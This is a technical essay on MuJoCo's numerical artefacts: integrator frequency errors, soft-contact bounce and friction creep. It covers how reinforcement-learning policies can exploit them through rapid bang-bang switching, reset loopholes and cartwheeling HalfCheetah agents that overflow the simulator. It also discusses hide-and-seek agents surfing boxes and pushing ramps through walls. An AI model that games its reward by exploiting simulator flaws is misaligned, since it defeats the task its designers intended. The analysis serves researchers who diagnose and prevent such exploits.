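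For example, a limb with an inertia of 0.01 kg·m² on a spring of 262 N·m per radian, with a damping ratio of 0.05, has a natural frequency of 25.8 Hz. With a 10 ms timestep, $\omega h$ is 1.62 and the computed frequency is 30 Hz, which is the third harmonic of a 10 Hz square wave. If the motor produces such a wave by switching between +2.62 and −2.62 N·m every 50 ms, the limb responds as follows.

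| Physics timestep | Computed natural frequency | Swing at 10 Hz, each way | Swing at 30 Hz, each way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | 30.0 Hz | 0.9° | 2.8° |
| 5 ms | 26.5 Hz | 0.9° | 0.8° |
| Exact solution | 25.8 Hz | 0.9° | 0.6° |

At a 10 ms timestep, most of the motion is a 30 Hz shake that is more than four times too large. The excess is a numerical artefact, since halving the timestep removes most of it, but the simulation does not diverge and MuJoCo issues no warning.

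The frequency error depends on the integrator. The implicit and implicitfast integrators treat springs explicitly, so they shift the frequency by the same amount as Euler. RK4 is much more accurate, and its frequency is only 0.6% too low at $\omega h = 1$. The discrete integrator lowers the frequency by 21% at the same $\omega h$ because its phase advance is $\arctan(\omega h)$. Its artificial damping also leaves almost no resonance for a policy to exploit.

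### Commands that alternate with the timestep

At $\omega h = 2$ the phase advance is half a turn, so the joint's displacement changes sign at every step. A push that also changes sign at every step then drives it directly. Starting from rest without damping, the displacement after $n$ steps is

$$|q_n| = 2n(n+1)\,|u|$$

Suppose the timestep is 10 ms, the joint's true natural frequency is 31.8 Hz, and the push alternates at 50 Hz. After ten steps, the simulated deflection is 220 times what a constant push would cause. In the exact solution, it would never exceed 2.5 times the constant-push deflection. Implicit damping stops the growth, and the deflection levels off at $1/(2\zeta)$ times the constant-push value, where $\zeta$ is the damping ratio.

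A policy can alternate its command at every timestep only if the frame skip is 1. With a longer odd frame skip, it can still excite this joint by reversing its command at every control step. When a command is held for five timesteps, three pushes go with the joint's swing and two go against it, which leaves a net of one push with the swing. The next hold has the opposite command and begins on the opposite phase of the swing, so its net push adds to the previous one. This drive is a fifth as strong as one that alternates every timestep, which is the 0.20 amplitude at 50 Hz in HalfCheetah's command. With an even frame skip, such as the 6 in DeepMind's humanoid, the pushes cancel within each hold, and the command has no component that alternates every timestep.

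### Contact as a damped spring

When a foot touches the ground in MuJoCo, the engine applies a spring and damper in the direction perpendicular to the surface. MuJoCo's *Modeling* chapter gives the motion of a single contact as approximately

$$a_c + d\,(bv + kr) = (1-d)\,a_u$$

Here $r$ is the gap between the surfaces, negative when they overlap, and $v$ is the speed at which they separate. The foot's actual acceleration is $a_c$, and its acceleration without contact force would be $a_u$. The stiffness $k$ and damping $b$ come from the solref setting. The impedance $d$, which comes from the solimp setting, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the contact can resist.

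The right-hand side distinguishes this model from an ordinary spring-damper, whose force depends only on overlap and speed. When a motor suddenly reverses, MuJoCo's solver includes the new torque when calculating the contact force. At an impedance of 0.95, it cancels about 95% of the resulting push into the ground within the same timestep, and only the remaining 5% drives the contact's spring. A spring-damper that omits the applied force starts every step with an error to correct, which MuJoCo's *Computation* chapter identifies as a cause of instability.

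Solref consists of a time constant and a damping ratio, with defaults of 0.02 s and 1. The default solimp raises the impedance smoothly from 0.9 at first touch to 0.95 at an overlap of 1 mm. MuJoCo converts these settings into

$$b = \frac{2}{d_w T_c}, \qquad k = \frac{d}{d_w^2\,T_c^2\,\zeta^2}$$

where $T_c$ is the time constant, $\zeta$ is the damping ratio and $d_w$ is the impedance at full width, here 0.95. Once the overlap reaches 1 mm, $d = d_w$ and the impedance cancels out of the products $db$ and $dk$. The contact's natural frequency is then

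$$\omega = \frac{1}{T_c\,\zeta}$$

which is 50 rad/s, or 7.96 Hz, at the default settings. At first touch, where the impedance is 0.9, it is 7.5 Hz. Both values lie inside the band that HalfCheetah's policy can command. Joint limits use the same kind of spring by default, so a policy that drives a joint against its stop meets a similar response.

The frequency does not depend on the robot's weight, because MuJoCo scales the contact force to the inertia behind the contact. It estimates that inertia only once, with the robot in its initial pose, to save time. According to the *Computation* chapter, the errors are usually modest but can become significant for long chains of bodies far from that pose. In severe cases, the contact becomes almost infinitely hard and the simulation diverges. The optional diagexact flag makes the engine calculate the inertia exactly at the current pose.

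The defaults also apply to some models that weren't written for MuJoCo. Newton, another physics engine, can run its models with MuJoCo's solver. According to Newton's *MuJoCo Integration*, Newton uses the same 0.02 s time constant and damping ratio of 1 when a shape's stiffness or damping is zero or negative.

Many robot models use much softer ground contact. In a GitHub discussion of Google's four-legged Barkour robot, the user Nate711 questioned a solimp setting that starts with an impedance of 0.015 and reaches full strength only at an overlap of 31 mm. The reply gave the foot's diameter as 35 mm. If solref has its default values, a small body resting under gravity would sink about 14 mm into such a contact, compared with 0.2 to 0.4 mm under the default solimp. The natural frequency at that depth would be about 3 Hz and rise as the foot pressed harder. The frequency at which a simulated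 robot bounces on its feet can therefore depend on settings that a modeller chose to help the solver, not on measurements of the real foot.

### Damping and bounce

With the default damping ratio of 1 (critical damping), the gain formula reduces to $1/(1+\rho^2)$. The gain is 1 for a constant push, 0.5 at the natural frequency, and about 0.39 for a 10 Hz push on the default contact. Because the gain falls steadily with frequency, no oscillating push displaces the contact further than a constant one would. A resonant peak appears only when the damping ratio is below $1/\sqrt2$, about 0.71.

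Lowering the damping ratio while keeping the time constant at 0.02 s raises the gain and makes the contact stiffer, which raises its natural frequency. Euler and the two implicit integrators compute the contact's damping explicitly, so the stability limit for explicit damping applies.

| Damping ratio | Natural frequency | Gain at that frequency | Longest stable timestep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 Hz | 0.5 | 16.6 ms |
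| 0.5 | 15.9 Hz | 1 | 12.4 ms |
| 0.2 | 39.8 Hz | 2.5 | 6.6 ms |
| 0.1 | 79.6 Hz | 5 | 3.6 ms |

To get a bouncy contact at 8 Hz, a modeller must lengthen the time constant in the same proportion as the damping ratio is reduced, for example to 0.1 s with a damping ratio of 0.2. A 10 Hz policy could then excite the resonance with its main rhythm rather than a harmonic. Modellers can also enter stiffness and damping directly, as negative numbers. A damping of zero gives a perfectly elastic collision.

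MuJoCo's refsafe flag, which is on by default, guards against contacts that are too stiff for the timestep by keeping the contact's time constant at no less than two physics timesteps. This leaves some margin at critical damping, where the stability limit is 1.2 timesteps. With a 10 ms timestep, the default time constant of 0.02 s is the minimum allowed. At 20 ms, refsafe would raise the time constant to 0.04 s and halve the natural frequency to 4 Hz, so lengthening the timestep can change the simulated ground as well as the accuracy of the solution.

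When the time constant is two timesteps, the damper cancels the landing speed in a single step. At critical damping, the spring then adds back at most a quarter of that speed. But the two-timestep minimum restricts only the time constant, and by the formula above, a contact at that minimum becomes unstable when its damping ratio is below 0.35.

For example, a small body might land at 1 m/s in a simulation with a 10 ms timestep, a contact time constant of 0.02 s and a damping ratio of 0.2. If it crosses the surface just after a step begins, the engine first detects the contact when the body is 10 mm deep. The spring term is then 625 m/s² and the damping term 100 m/s². The integrator applies both for the whole step, so the body leaves the ground at about 6.2 m/s, with 39 times the kinetic energy it landed with. Because a contact can only push, the instability appears as a violent bounce instead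 of a growing oscillation around the surface. A policy that taps a foot with these contact settings on the ground could gain energy at many of its landings. With a damping ratio of 1, the same landing gives a speed of at most 0.25 m/s, and the body settles without leaving the ground.

The discrete integrator closes this gap by keeping contacts stable at any timestep. A contact that is too stiff for the timestep could still rebound, so under this integrator refsafe substitutes the stiffest spring that does not bounce whenever the time constant multiplied by the damping ratio is less than one timestep. In the landing example the product is 4 ms, so refsafe would replace the contact's spring.

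A real rubber foot that lifts off and lands again within a few milliseconds may still be compressed from the previous landing, which changes the force of the next one. The *Computation* chapter states that MuJoCo leaves this effect out by assuming that all objects recover their shape before the next contact.

### Friction and slip

A vibrating foot can move a robot only if the ground resists its forward and backward strokes differently. Under Coulomb's law, the standard law of dry friction, friction opposes sliding with a force equal to a coefficient $\mu$ times the force pressing the surfaces together. This removes energy from the slide as fast as the load allows. According to the *Computation* chapter, MuJoCo's contact model relaxes this law so that friction may remove less energy than the maximum, and slip can begin only with some motion perpendicular to the surface.

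Both effects follow from how the engine builds the contact force. In the default friction model, called the pyramidal cone, the force on a foot is a sum of slanted pushes. Each combines an upward push with a sideways one and has its own spring and damper. For a block sliding forward at speed $v_t$ and rising at speed $v_n$, the damper on the backward-slanting push acts on the combined speed

$$v_n - \mu v_t$$

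Sliding forward at $v_t$ therefore affects that damper in the same way as falling at $\mu v_t$, so the damper pushes the block upward as well as backward.

A small block sliding at 1 m/s, with a friction coefficient of 0.5, the default contact settings and a 10 ms timestep, gains about 0.4 m/s of upward velocity from the upward push in one step. It hops roughly 7 mm and stays in the air for nearly 80 ms. About a third of the energy lost from the sliding motion in that step goes into the hop, whereas Coulomb friction would turn all of it into heat. With a 2 ms timestep, the hop is about 1 mm.

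MuJoCo's developers call these deviations "numerically small yet undesirable". They also argue that the deviations are partly realistic for soft materials, because an object resting in a soft surface should rise a little when pushed sideways. The estimate above suggests that the size of the deviations depends on the sliding speed and the timestep. But a sliding block that hops still experiences the same average friction as Coulomb's law gives, because every backward push comes with a proportional upward push, and over many hops the upward pushes must average out to the block's weight.

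The soft model also lets a foot creep under a sideways load when real friction would hold it still. Friction in MuJoCo resists sideways speed but has no spring to pull the foot back to where it was. With elliptic cones, an alternative friction model, and otherwise default settings, a steady push that would accelerate a free foot at 5 m/s² makes it creep at about 3 to 5 mm/s. When slip is a problem, the *Modeling* chapter recommends elliptic cones, a tight solver tolerance and a large value of impratio, which strengthens friction relative to the perpendicular force. Nate711 noted that other four-legged robot models set impratio to 100. Another option is the Noslip solver, which recalculates the friction forces without the softness, but the developers have seen it cause instabilities in models with complex contacts.

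Neither the hopping nor the creep has a preferred direction. If a motor drives a foot back and forth with equal strokes under equal load, the foot slips equally both ways and the robot stays where it is. To move the robot, a policy has to make the strokes differ, most simply by changing how hard the foot presses down. Suppose the load alternates between 0.5 and 1.5 times its average, while the motor pushes sideways with a force equal to $\mu$ times the average load. The foot then slips on the light stroke and grips on the heavy one. Coulomb friction also allows this, and some real robots move by vibrating this way, so such travel is not in itself a numerical artefact.

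Creep adds a smaller effect of the same kind. A foot creeps faster when it presses lightly, because the impedance is lower at a shallow overlap. With the 5 m/s² push above, the difference in creep between the strokes could produce a net drift of about 1 mm/s. Over a 50-second HalfCheetah episode, that would add 5 to 7 cm of travel and little more than one point of reward. The bounce from an underdamped contact produces far more motion.

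MuJoCo's documentation describes both friction properties, and the equations show how a policy could combine them with uneven loading to produce thrust. Neither chapter of the documentation reports a robot that gained thrust from these properties. It remains a conjecture that a trained policy has used them to gain significant thrust beyond what Coulomb friction would allow.

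## Why reward-driven learning finds rapid switching

A flaw in the simulated physics affects what a policy learns only if triggering it raises the reward. In HalfCheetah, the penalty for violent commands is small, but only some of the motion they cause earns reward.

### What a jump is worth

HalfCheetah receives 20 points per metre of forward movement and loses 0.6 points for each control step with all six motors at full command. An artefact that throws it 1 m forward in one control step therefore offsets the penalty for 33 such steps. At full command, the reward for moving forward matches the penalty once the robot advances 3 cm per control step, or 0.6 m/s.

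The penalty does not depend on how commands change, so switching is penalized more than holding steady only when it replaces a smaller command. To produce an average command of 0.2, a policy can hold 0.2, for a penalty of 0.004 points per control step, or spend 60% of the steps at +1 and 40% at −1, for a penalty of 0.1. The extra penalty per step is less than the reward for 5 mm of travel.

Forward and backward movements cancel over an episode, so an artefact adds reward only if it leaves the body further forward. A foot that shakes on the spot adds none, and neither does a torso that jerks 10 cm forward and then 10 cm back.

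Training algorithms usually maximise the discounted sum, though, and there the cancellation is incomplete. If the robot gains $d$ metres and loses them $k$ control steps later, the discounted value of the two movements together is

$$20\,d\,(1-\gamma^{k})$$

With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, a common choice, a robot that lurches forward 1 m and moves back the same distance 100 control steps (5 seconds) later still gains 12.7 points of discounted reward.

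If a task rewards the speed measured at the end of each control step, backward motion may not cancel the reward for forward motion. With an even frame skip, a body that reverses direction at every physics timestep could be measured moving forward at 1 m/s every time, even though it goes nowhere. A cap on the rewarded speed, such as the 10 m/s in DeepMind's Cheetah task, limits the reward for a single violent throw but not for a small, steady vibration that stays below the cap.

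### The automatic reset as a possible loophole

MuJoCo's automatic reset returns HalfCheetah to a horizontal position of zero. If the robot is 5 m behind the start when this happens during a control step, the reward formula counts the reset as a 5 m forward jump, worth 100 points. A policy might therefore be able to gain reward by backing away and then crashing the simulation.

Over a whole episode, the robot cannot gain from the reset, because it loses 100 points on its way to −5 m and the reset only restores them. Discounting makes the manoeuvre worse, because the loss comes first. Backing up at 1 m/s takes 100 control steps, and with $\gamma = 0.99$ the whole manoeuvre has a discounted value of about −27 points, before the penalty for motor commands.

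A crash can still add reward when the robot is behind the start, because the robot has already been penalized for moving backward and the reset returns it to the start. But HalfCheetah's default observation omits the horizontal position, so the policy cannot distinguish a robot at −5 m from one at +30 m, which would lose 600 points from the same reset. Crashing would raise the average reward only while the policy tends to drift backward, as it might early in training.

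The discounted reward is higher when the forward jump comes before the backward one. Suppose a fault throws the robot 1,000 m forward in one control step, adding 20,000 points, and the reset subtracts those points in the next step. The two rewards cancel in the episode's total, but with a discount factor of 0.99 the discounted sum is still 200 points, as much as for running 10 m. If the task ended the episode before subtracting the points, the robot would keep all 20,000.

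MuJoCo checks positions and velocities at the start of each physics timestep. A task that calls its ordinary step function can therefore compute a reward from an absurd position at the end of a control step, before the next call resets the robot. According to Tassa and colleagues, DeepMind's dm_control splits the function into two parts and runs them in reverse order. This puts the position and velocity checks straight after the update, so a reset they trigger takes effect before the task calculates the reward.

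Older versions of the Gymnasium tasks, which used an earlier Python interface called mujoco-py, probably stopped with an error instead. OpenAI's *API reference* for mujoco-py lists a class that turns off exceptions for MuJoCo warnings, which implies that warnings normally raised exceptions. According to the Farama Foundation, the tasks have used MuJoCo's own Python interface since version 4. The foundation's description of HalfCheetah mentions no check for a failed simulation. These reset scenarios are derived from the reward formula and the order of the checks, not from recorded cases.

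### Why the best commands are often the extreme ones

Even where the physics is accurate, the largest available command often earns the most reward. Control theorists call a controller "bang-bang" if it jumps between its two limits. Work from the 1950s and 1960s showed that such controllers are optimal for many problems in which a system must reach a target as fast as possible.

Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, apply the same theory to reinforcement learning. They consider a system with a single command $a$ between −1 and 1, whose state $s$ changes as

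$$\dot s = f(s) + g(s)\,a$$

and a controller that maximises the total of a reward $r(s)$ minus a charge $c(a)$ for the command. Let $p$ measure how much the future reward would rise if each part of the state increased slightly. By Pontryagin's maximum principle, a standard result in optimal control, the best command at each moment is the one that maximises

$$w\,a - c(a), \qquad w = p^{T} g(s)$$

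Here $w$ is the future reward gained per unit of command. The form of the charge determines the answer.

| Charge for the command | Best command |
|---|---|
| None | +1 when $w$ is positive, −1 when it is negative |
| $\lvert a\rvert$ | +1 when $w > 1$, −1 when $w < -1$, otherwise 0 |
| $a^2$ | $w/2$, cut off at −1 and 1 |

Without a penalty on the command, the expression is linear in $a$, so its maximum is at one end of the allowed range. An intermediate command can be best only when $w$ is exactly zero.

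HalfCheetah has a quadratic penalty on motor commands, which generally does not lead to bang-bang control, but the penalty's weight is only 0.1. Let $w$ be the future reward gained per unit of command on one motor. If this effect is roughly linear over one control step, the best command is $5w$, clipped to the limits of ±1, which it reaches when $w$ is 0.2 points. The reward for forward travel is 20 points per metre, so 0.2 points corresponds to 1 cm. The best command for a motor is therefore the largest one available whenever a unit of command on that motor moves the robot more than 1 cm further forward in the long run.

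The linear form of the theory fits MuJoCo only approximately. Motor torques enter the equation of motion linearly, but the contact forces also depend on the torques, and that dependence changes when a foot lifts or starts to slip.

How often an extreme command reverses depends on how often $w$ changes sign. To move a cart from one resting point to another in the least time, a controller reverses only once, pushing at full force for half the distance and braking at full force for the rest. If a larger swing of a resonating joint raises the reward, however, $w$ changes sign with the joint's velocity, and the best command reverses twice in every cycle of the vibration.

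Switching between extremes can also substitute for a gentle command. When $w$ stays at zero for a while, a controller restricted to the two extremes may have to switch infinitely often in a finite time, which control theorists call chattering. Seyde and colleagues note that chattering cannot occur in their discrete-time setting. A policy can still switch at every control step, the fastest rate available.

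### Policies restricted to two commands per motor

Reinforcement learning policies for robots usually draw each command from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) centred on the neural network's output. Seyde and colleagues tested how much intermediate commands matter by replacing the Gaussian with a choice between each motor's smallest and largest commands. A six-motor cheetah then has only $2^6 = 64$ possible sets of commands.

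They made this change in four training algorithms: PPO, SAC, MPO and DreamerV2, which learns from images and builds its own model of the task. They trained the policies on DeepMind's Control Suite, where the tasks included making a cheetah and a four-legged robot run, a humanoid and a dog walk, and a finger spin an object. Six of the eight tasks had no penalty on commands.

The restricted policies' learning curves generally matched those of the ordinary policies, and in some cases were better. In one of the clearest exceptions, the restricted policy learned to swing up a pole and balance it on a cart, but it still incurred the penalty for full commands while balancing. SAC sometimes settled too early on a poor policy in tasks with few motors, and DreamerV2 did badly at spinning the object with only extreme commands.

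Seyde and colleagues sorted the commands of trained MPO policies over 1,000 steps into 11 ranges and found that the Gaussian policies also consistently used the extremes, most of all on the finger, walker and four-legged tasks. They also trained new policies to copy a Gaussian one. The two-command copies performed well on every task except the humanoid, so the intermediate commands of the original had contributed little.

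However, a count of command values does not show how quickly they alternate. A motor held at +1 for 500 steps and then at −1 for 500 gives the same count as one that reverses at every step. The study is therefore strong evidence that training favours extreme commands on these tasks, but weaker evidence that it favours rapid switching. It also does not show that the policies relied on numerical errors. Both kinds of policy were about equally robust to altered masses, friction, damping and body shapes, and to delayed or noisy sensors. These changes do not make the engine solve its equations more accurately, so the tests might not expose a numerical artefact.

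Seyde and colleagues suggest that bang-bang commands cause little trouble because the body smooths them, as a heavy limb barely moves before the torque reverses. This explanation holds for a free joint but not near a resonance.

They also tested penalties for large commands. On tasks where reward was rare, the Gaussian policies learned to reduce the penalty and ended with no reward, while the policies restricted to full commands solved the tasks because they could not reduce it. This is a practical reason for leaving such penalties out at first. The Farama Foundation's guide for new robots recommends a penalty weight of zero for prototyping, to be raised as needed. Its example with a four-legged robot uses 0.001, a hundredth of HalfCheetah's weight. With a weight of zero, theory predicts bang-bang commands.

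Seyde and colleagues conclude that total reward is not enough to compare algorithms on benchmarks, since maximising it "may exploit both simulation and task peculiarities". An algorithm gets no credit for a smooth gait if the task does not penalise extreme or rapidly changing commands. On real hardware, constant full reversals waste energy and wear out the machine.

In *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty*, Xie, Karol and Hodgins (2026) trained characters in MuJoCo to imitate recorded motion. They report that policies trained only on task reward often produce unrealistic, high-frequency commands, even when the task is to copy high-quality motion data. Rapid switching can therefore arise without a reward for forward speed. Xie and colleagues attribute it to overly sensitive policies, in which a small change in the character's state causes a large change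 in the command.

That diagnosis fits the instability that arises when a policy acts like a stiff spring but updates its force only once per control step. The command limits keep the oscillation from growing indefinitely, so the motor can end up alternating between its extremes.

### Command rate and torque limits

If rapid switching is useful, giving a policy more commands per second should raise its reward. Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) tested this in *Learning to Locomote* by varying the frame skip, which sets how often the policy issues commands. They used the PyBullet physics engine and the TD3 algorithm, and averaged each experiment over ten runs.

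The best setting depended on the robot. The two-legged Walker and one-legged Hopper learned best with a new command at every environment step. The four-legged Ant did best with each command held for two steps, and the humanoid with three or four. HalfCheetah was not particularly sensitive to the setting. Reda and colleagues conclude that command rates that are too high or too low usually harm learning. The results do not support a general rule that faster commands earn more reward.

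Where frequent commands did help, the reward curves cannot show why. A hopping robot that corrects its balance more often may fall less. The amount of training also differed, because the algorithm updated the policy once per control step and a longer frame skip therefore meant fewer updates for the same amount of simulated time. The tests ran in PyBullet, so they do not measure any effect of MuJoCo's integrators or contacts.

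Reda and colleagues report an earlier experiment in which Farzad Abdolhosseini multiplied the default torque limits by factors from 0.6 to 1.6 and trained policies with PPO. Higher limits produced higher rewards. With lower limits, training was more likely to get stuck on a poor gait, and below some threshold the robot failed to walk at all.

This result gives anyone who tunes a task by its reward an incentive to choose strong motors, which make a good gait easier to discover. But Reda and colleagues warn that strong motors also encourage unnatural movement, and they suggest starting with high torque limits and lowering them as training proceeds. In a task such as HalfCheetah, stronger motors also reduce the penalty for producing a given torque, because the penalty depends on the command and not on the torque. Doubling a motor's gearing doubles the available torque for the same penalty.

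### From exploration noise to an exploit

A policy can learn to use a flaw only after its commands have triggered it. According to *DeepMind Control Suite* (2018), the original description of DeepMind's benchmark tasks, simulated physics "can easily destabilise and diverge", mostly because of time-stepping errors. The random variation that training adds to commands is well suited to triggering these errors.

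In the common Gaussian method, the algorithm draws new noise for every motor at every control step. The noise at one step is unrelated to the noise at the next, so it contains every frequency the policy can command, up to full reversals at each step. A person testing a robot by hand is more likely to try smooth movements.

Xie and colleagues attribute the jitter they observed to this noise. They say it creates unrealistic high-frequency commands, some of which earn high reward, and training then fits the policy to those commands. In their experiments, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 on each joint's target angle, and the policy set new targets 30 times per second. Training usually converged after about 5 million samples.

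Clipping commands to the allowed range makes extreme values more common. Suppose an untrained HalfCheetah policy draws each command from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. About 32% of the draws fall outside the allowed range and become exactly −1 or 1. A given motor's command then switches from one limit to the other between consecutive control steps 5% of the time, or about once per second.

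Somewhere among the six motors, a run of five alternating full commands occurs by chance about once per episode, and a run of ten about once in 8,000 episodes. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to produce a long vibration often enough to learn from, but training can build one from shorter pieces.

The update rule shows how this happens. In a basic policy-gradient method, which PPO refines, each sample pushes the mean command $\mu$ in a given state by an amount proportional to

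$$A\,\frac{a-\mu}{\delta^{2}}$$

where $a$ is the command that the algorithm tried, $\delta$ is the standard deviation of the noise, and $A$ is the advantage, meaning how much better the outcome was than expected. If a command above the mean was followed by an unusually good outcome, the mean moves up.

Suppose a foot travels slightly further when the motor pushes in the direction the joint is already moving. Random noise will sometimes push that way, and those samples will have a positive advantage on average. HalfCheetah's observation includes the joint velocities, so the network can learn to push the joint in whichever direction it is moving, a rule that applies throughout the vibration. The rule may be too weak to notice at first, but as the updates strengthen it, the policy produces the vibration more often, which supplies more samples of the same kind.

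Even tiny gains can drive this process. Suppose that switching gives an average advantage of 0.2 points, the value of 1 cm of travel, while other causes vary outcomes by a standard deviation of 10 points. The advantage would be undetectable in a single trial. Averaging over 10,000 independent samples reduces the random error to 0.1 points, half the advantage, which then starts to become detectable. The 8,192 parallel simulations that Zakka and colleagues used for their robot hand would produce nearly that many samples at every control step.

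The cut-off can then make the behaviour hard to unlearn. If the mean command moves to 3, with a standard deviation of 1, the cut-off sets about 98% of the sampled commands to exactly 1. Nearly all samples then produce the same motion, so the algorithm gets little information about whether a gentler command would do better. If the training code limits the command before the task calculates its penalty, the penalty is also barely larger for a mean of 3 than for a mean of 1.5.

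Researchers add another stage of selection when they choose among trained policies. They often repeat training with different random seeds and adjust the settings between runs. If 5% of runs find an exploit, the chance that at least one of ten runs finds it is about 40%. If the exploit earns more reward than any intended gait, researchers who keep the run with the highest reward will keep the exploit whenever it appears. The reward total doesn't show whether a policy uses an exploit, and Tassa and colleagues say that watching the simulation is often critical when an agent has found an exploit in the physics.

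## Recorded cases in MuJoCo and other simulators

In the best-documented case of a learning agent breaking MuJoCo, a HalfCheetah agent did so by rolling in a series of cartwheels, not by vibrating its joints. Zhang, Rajan and colleagues (2021) came across it while testing whether a program could choose a learning algorithm's settings better than an expert, and reported it in *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*.

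### Cartwheels in HalfCheetah

The algorithm, called PETS, plans its commands instead of learning a policy. It trains several neural networks on motion recorded in MuJoCo to predict how the robot will move. At each control step, it generates many sequences of motor commands, uses the networks to estimate the reward of each, and generates new sequences similar to the best ones for the next round. After the last round, it carries out the start of the resulting plan in MuJoCo and plans again. With the expert's settings, PETS tried 500 sequences in each of five rounds, and each sequence covered 30 control steps, or 1.5 s.

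Each agent trained for 300 trials of 1,000 control steps, or about four hours of simulated time. Zhang and colleagues compared several ways of choosing the settings, including population-based training, which trains many agents side by side. Every five trials, this method replaces the lowest-scoring fifth with copies of agents from the highest-scoring fifth and changes the copies' settings. The team tuned the networks' training settings and the planner's settings in separate experiments.

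Some of the tuned agents learned to cartwheel continuously, which let them move much faster than running did. In the experiment on network training, the top five members of one population averaged a return of around 50,000. At HalfCheetah's standard rate of 20 points per metre, that is about 2,500 m in 50 seconds, or 50 m/s (180 km/h). In the planner experiment, most agents from two of the other tuning methods scored around 10,000, which corresponds to about 10 m/s.

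In HalfCheetah, the best automatically tuned agents scored about ten times as much as agents with the expert's settings. In Hopper, the one-legged task, they scored only 1.5 to 2 times as much. Much of the larger gain in HalfCheetah therefore probably came from the switch to rolling rather than from better running.

Some runs became so fast that the simulation failed with a numerical overflow, an error in which a computed number becomes too large to represent. The failure was repeatable within this study, occurring in the original search, in a search that tuned all the settings together, and when the team trained new agents with the best settings. It was common enough among the successful agents that the team stopped plotting a population's learning curve once the error had halted a third of its members.

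The blog post *The importance of hyperparameter optimization for model-based reinforcement learning* (Lambert, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), which has the same title as the paper, gives the approximate wording of MuJoCo's acceleration warning: "Nan, Inf or huge value in QACC at DOF 0. The simulation is unstable." DOF 0 is HalfCheetah's horizontal motion. The time in the message is 40.42 s, about four-fifths of the way through an episode, so the agent would already have collected most of its reward.

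### How the agents came to roll, and what may have failed

In HalfCheetah, the cheetah has to fall before it can roll, and falling at first lowers the reward. One version of population-based training periodically replaced poor performers with earlier, better ones. When this version tuned the planner, the agents reliably learned to run fast but never learned to roll. Zhang and colleagues explain that it removed stumbling agents before they could learn to roll. The ordinary version kept some of them long enough to find this faster gait. It also helped that a HalfCheetah episode continues after a fall.

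Performance in the network-training experiment dropped by 75% when population-based training copied a successful agent without its recorded motion. A planner can exploit only the simulator behavior that its networks can predict. An agent that inherited recordings of fast rolling could learn to predict it without rediscovering it.

Zhang and colleagues do not isolate the numerical cause. In one figure caption they attribute the failure to a bug in MuJoCo, and in another to a bug in the HalfCheetah environment. They do not report running the simulation with a shorter timestep, recording the robot's energy or testing in a second engine.

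The simulation would have been coarse for motion this fast. If the rolling body had a radius of about 0.5 m, it would have to spin at about 100 rad/s, or 16 turns per second, to travel at 50 m/s. It would turn 57 degrees in each 10 ms timestep and about 0.8 of a turn during each motor command. A foot could be well above the ground at one timestep and deep below it at the next.

Two errors described earlier could add energy under these conditions: the violent rebound from a contact detected late, and the integrator's error in fast rotation. The rotation error could make the robot roll faster, which would increase the error further. This explanation is still a hypothesis, but it would be consistent with a speed that increases until the simulation fails.

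The model's equations may also allow some of this speed, because HalfCheetah's motors have no speed limit. A return of 50,000 is therefore strong evidence of unrealistic motion, but it is not enough to determine how much of that motion came from the integrator's errors.

Zhang and colleagues used version 3 of the task in 2021, before MuJoCo had its implicit integrators, so their result does not show how the same gait would behave under implicitfast or the discrete integrator.

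Lambert and colleagues describe the cartwheeling as exploitative, but they also take the high scores as a sign that existing algorithms have more potential than researchers had assumed. That is hard to infer from HalfCheetah alone, because a planner can raise the return tenfold either by finding a better gait or by finding a flaw in the simulation. The broken simulations more directly support the post's other conclusion, that the field needs new benchmark tasks.

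### Hide-and-seek agents

In 2020, Baker and colleagues trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in MuJoCo. The hiders earned reward for staying hidden, and the seekers for finding them. The agents could move boxes, ramps and walls and lock them in place, and the hiders had a head start. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes the case among 26 anecdotes about unexpected behaviour in AI systems.

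In early versions, the play area had no boundary, so the hiders always won by picking up a wall and running backward forever, holding it between themselves and the seekers. This strategy did not depend on any error in the physics. Baker's team enclosed the area and added a penalty for leaving it.

Later, the seekers learned to "surf" on boxes. They brought a box to a ramp that the hiders had locked, used the ramp to climb onto the box, and rode it to the hiders' shelter. Baker's team explained in a blog post, quoted by Dharna and colleagues, that the agents moved by applying a force to their own bodies, which worked whether or not they were touching the ground.

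A person standing on a box cannot propel it across the floor this way. To move forward, the person must push backward on the box, and the two forces cancel for the pair as a whole. In the simulation, the force came from outside both bodies. If the agent has mass $m$, the box has mass $M$ and the two move together, a force $F$ accelerates them at

$$a = \frac{F}{m+M}$$

when friction with the floor is negligible. This follows correctly from the simulated forces, so a shorter timestep would not prevent it. Box surfing is a modelling gap in the way the agents move. It requires a steady push and no rapid switching.

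The hiders exploited a different flaw by pushing a ramp into a corner of the play area at the right angle, which forced it through the wall, where the seekers could no longer use it. Baker's team attributed this to MuJoCo's contact physics. Soft contact allows some overlap, but with the default contact settings, a steady push that would accelerate a free ramp at 10 m/s² presses it only about 0.2 mm into the wall.

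Something else must therefore have let the ramp through, unless the contacts were much softer than the default. In a corner, two walls push on the ramp in different directions, and the engine might have failed to find forces that kept the ramp out of both. Once the ramp was deep enough in a wall, the contact force might also have pushed it toward the far side. These explanations are conjectures, because the account does not give the contact settings or forces.

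Dharna and colleagues do not give a numerical gain for either behaviour or describe how the team fixed them. Their account is good evidence that learning agents exploited MuJoCo models, since it comes from the people who built the environment, but it is not evidence that the agents used rapid motor commands to do so.

The same collection groups these agents with a simulated humanoid that Batra and colleagues trained in 2024. Their algorithm searched for many different gaits, including ones in which the feet rarely touched the ground. After the team removed a rule that ended the episode when the torso dropped too low, the humanoid fell over and used its hips to glide forward. Dharna and colleagues describe this as exploiting bugs in the physics engine, but they describe no physically impossible motion. Without further measurements, the glide is better evidence of an unexpected gait than of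 a simulator error.

### A claim about joint vibration in Hopper and Walker2d

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) states more directly that agents in Hopper and Walker2d, a two-legged walking task, can discover "physics exploits", including unnatural joint vibrations and leaning postures that increase forward speed. The paper proposes a training method that gives less weight to rewards the agent is unsure about, and tests it partly on these two tasks.

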